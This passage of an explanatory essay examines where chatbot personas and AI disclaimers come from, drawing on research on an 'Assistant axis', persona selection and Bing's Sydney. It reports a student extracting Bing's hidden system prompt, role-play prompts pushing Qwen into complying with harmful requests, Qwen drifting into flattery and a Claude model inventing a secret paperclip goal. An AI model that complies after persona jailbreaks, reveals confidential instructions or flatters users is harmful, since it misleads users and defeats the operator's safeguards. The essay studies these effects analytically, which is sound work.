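Comparing the base model with the finished assistant should then show whether post-training introduced the habit, but the comparison can mislead because a base model can contain part of the cause of a habit without showing the habit itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of small models, tried to give a model's future assistant character certain values from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that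 chance could explain. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

Where the tester puts the persona also matters. In the app, it goes in a user message below the app's system prompt. Developers using the API often write it into the system prompt instead. Comparing such an API run with the app would mean removing the app's system prompt and adding one with the persona at the same time.

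The model playing the lighthouse keeper hasn't necessarily broken a rule, either. Saying "As an AI language model" would be a mistake in that role, so a model trained to disclose what it is and to follow instructions could leave the phrase out without conflict. A stricter test would be for the user to ask sincerely, partway through the role-play, whether they are talking to a person.

### When the persona doesn't work

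Now suppose the reply is "As an AI, I can't enjoy rain, but a lighthouse keeper might." We can't tell from this one reply whether the trained habit was too strong for the prompt to override, the system prompt required the disclaimer, or the model is bad at staying in character.

Lu and colleagues found that AI disclaimers can persist without a product's instructions. They told models to take on 50 roles close to an assistant's usual work, such as lawyer or debugger, then asked questions like "Who are you?" The models typically accepted the role but still identified themselves as AI. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, said it was a language model named Qwen.

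The researchers then pushed the model's activations directly away from their usual pattern. Qwen now responded as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The model could already play a human debugger, but the prompt had been too weak to make it do so. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't alter activations, but a tester can still try the same persona through the API without the product's system prompt. If the disclaimer disappears, the system prompt was contributing to it.

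Some limits hold even outside a conversation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for making a biological weapon, without formatting it as a chat. The model changed the subject every time. A system prompt can't have caused this, so the limit must be in the weights.

### A hidden self or one more role

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose had asked it about a "shadow self", so the model may simply have written the character he invited. Some people instead saw Sydney as the chatbot's true self, which Microsoft had been hiding behind a polite search assistant.

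Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023 that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand how language models behave. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop this idea. They describe a model as learning to write many characters during pre-training, as a novelist does, because predicting text requires predicting what the people in it will say. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the travel agent and the Assistant are both roles, and the Assistant is the default because of training.

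In one of their examples, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about a secret goal. The model completed it with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal in stories and thought experiments about dangerous AI. Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded making paperclips, so the model probably picked a secret that suited a fictional AI character. A user who coaxes a chatbot into revealing what it "really" wants may get the same kind of answer.

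Human characters seem to influence the Assistant too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. In the *persona selection model*, a short public statement of the theory, Anthropic writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

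There are serious reasons to doubt that the characters fully explain the model's behavior. Some people picture the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims at all. A possibility between these two is that post-training adds a simple router that switches between characters. If a company rewarded its model for keeping users engaged, the router might learn to switch to a nosy character whenever a conversation flagged, even if none of the characters aimed to keep users engaged.

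Marks and colleagues report some evidence against the pure operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless mathematics problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's text, including the result of the flip. In its continuations, the flip led to the mathematics problem 88% of the time and to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances, so post-training had evidently affected more than the Assistant's own replies.

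This is weak evidence for a hidden self, though, because the Assistant openly shows the same preference. Evidence for a hidden self would have to show an aim that the Assistant lacks and that keeps appearing under unrelated prompts. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a forum post that applies their theory to alignment methods, also treats how far the persona's influence extends as an open question.

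The popular argument fails even if the shoggoth view is right and the chatbot's persona is a mask, because the mask would come mainly from post-training. Removing it with a prompt would show one part of the model overriding another, and the interface would play little part.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

To see what happens inside a model when it changes character, Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from reviewer and tutor to ghost and hive. For each one they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, and another model judged how fully each reply was in character. They averaged the activations for each role, did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally, and subtracted:

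Assistant Axis = average for normal replies − average for fully played roles

A reply's position on this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character. The judge counted a role as fully played only if the model didn't mention being an AI, so the axis partly measures AI disclaimers. But the researchers found a similar direction when they looked only for the main way the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The pattern was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

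The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects and no system prompt for the model being tested. Coding and writing kept all three models near the Assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from that end, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen began with cautious answers and ended by calling the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind". This conversation had no system prompt, but a user who saw the same change in an app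 might suspect that the company had altered its system prompt.

Ordinary requests can move a model back out of a persona. After a role-play prompt made Qwen act as a dishonest information broker, a series of requests for explanations and practical advice returned it to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. A tester who sets up a persona and checks for disclaimers ten messages later may therefore no longer be testing that persona.

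A model's distance from its default Assistant character only partly predicts how it behaves. The correlation between a model's position and its rate of harmful answers was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to allow a range of behaviour rather than reveal one particular self.

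Lu and colleagues could also keep a model near its default by correcting its activations as it wrote:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activation's position is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the position to 5. It would leave a position of 7 unchanged. This correction reduced harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four standard tests. If a company added it to a product, persona prompts would fail more often even with the same weights and system prompt.

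Microsoft dealt with Sydney more crudely, by limiting Bing conversations to five turns. This interface change made up for a weakness in the model.

Most of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the completions mention therapists and consultants more often and people with a spiritual purpose less often. The researchers conclude that the Assistant inherits its helpfulness mainly from human characters, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

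Other studies find continuity between base models and assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early versions of OLMo-3, and these directions still steered the finished assistant. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the activations of both base and tuned models. These results show that a base model already represents traits and emotions that a persona can draw on, but not that it has the persona's habits.

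AI disclaimers may depend more on what post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite research that found that a few internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only in post-trained models. These features often relate to refusals, to the chat template's markers or to questions about the model's emotions. The axis study is limited because it didn't use frontier models or test step-by-step reasoning, and AI models played the users.

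### Character training that stays in one context

A trained habit can also be missing under a persona because the training did not cover that context. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is true of disclaimers, a model could learn to give them when it answers as an assistant but not when it plays a lighthouse keeper. Their disappearance would then show that the training was narrow, and would not be evidence that they came from the system prompt.

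This is in some tension with the persona selection account, which Lindsey helped write. Some of the best evidence for it comes from narrow training with surprisingly broad effects. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. The account explains this by what the training suggests about the character, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. When the user's prompt asks for insecure code, the same training no longer has the broad effect.

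The two observations may be compatible. A disclaimer in a chat may suggest very little about a character beyond how it talks in chats. Šekrst got diary entries about human days from a small assistant model, which fits this explanation. However, Lindsey's remark is a general judgement about Claude, not a measurement of how far any particular habit carries over.

### When a chatbot recites its instructions

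A user can ask a chatbot to reveal its system prompt instead of inferring it from a change in behaviour. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got Bing's chatbot to recite a list of rules that gave its name as Sydney and prohibited it from disclosing that name. Another student obtained a very similar list, and Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. The name that had seemed to belong to a hidden self was therefore in the system prompt, but the list contained no instruction to declare love for a columnist, as the chatbot did in one conversation.

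Claude's description of unpublished prompt text in September 2026 is harder to assess. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. Claude said it would use the tool if a user asked it to and confirmed that they understood the chat would end permanently. It would also use the tool as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to change direction and a clear warning. The published prompt for the earlier Fable 5 mentioned only a single warning, so Claude wasn't simply repeating that text. It could still have drawn on its training or filled in plausible details.

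One check is to ask again in new chats and from different accounts, without suggesting what the system prompt might contain. Invented details tend to vary. Matching answers are better evidence, but the model could also have learned them in training, since people have posted many system prompts online. For example, a current model that called itself Sydney might only be repeating a famous story.

Dates can help rule out the possibility that a model is repeating rules it saw in training. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, and its published system prompt gained new rules about song lyrics that September. If the model recited those rules accurately, it would almost certainly be reading them from the conversation's hidden text. The tester would then have some reason to trust its account of the unpublished blocks, though it could still omit or paraphrase parts of them.

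A rule that Claude recites should also predict its behaviour. If Claude's account is right, it should ask for confirmation when a user asks it to end a chat in the app. A tester could try this several times in ordinary chats where nobody has mentioned the rule. If Claude ended the chat immediately, its account would be wrong or incomplete.

Asking a persona to describe its habits is less reliable than observing them. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' stated intentions about sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with their behaviour when both came from the same session. In separate sessions the correlation was −0.07, and giving the models personas raised it only to 0.09. A travel-agent persona that calls itself inquisitive may ask no more questions than before, so counting its questions is a better test.

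Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise changes to its own system prompts, because the prompt it is running under might influence the summary. Instead, he has GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from another company, compare the published texts and summarise the changes. Even an exact copy of a system prompt would show only which instructions the model received, not whether they caused a habit such as asking clarifying questions.
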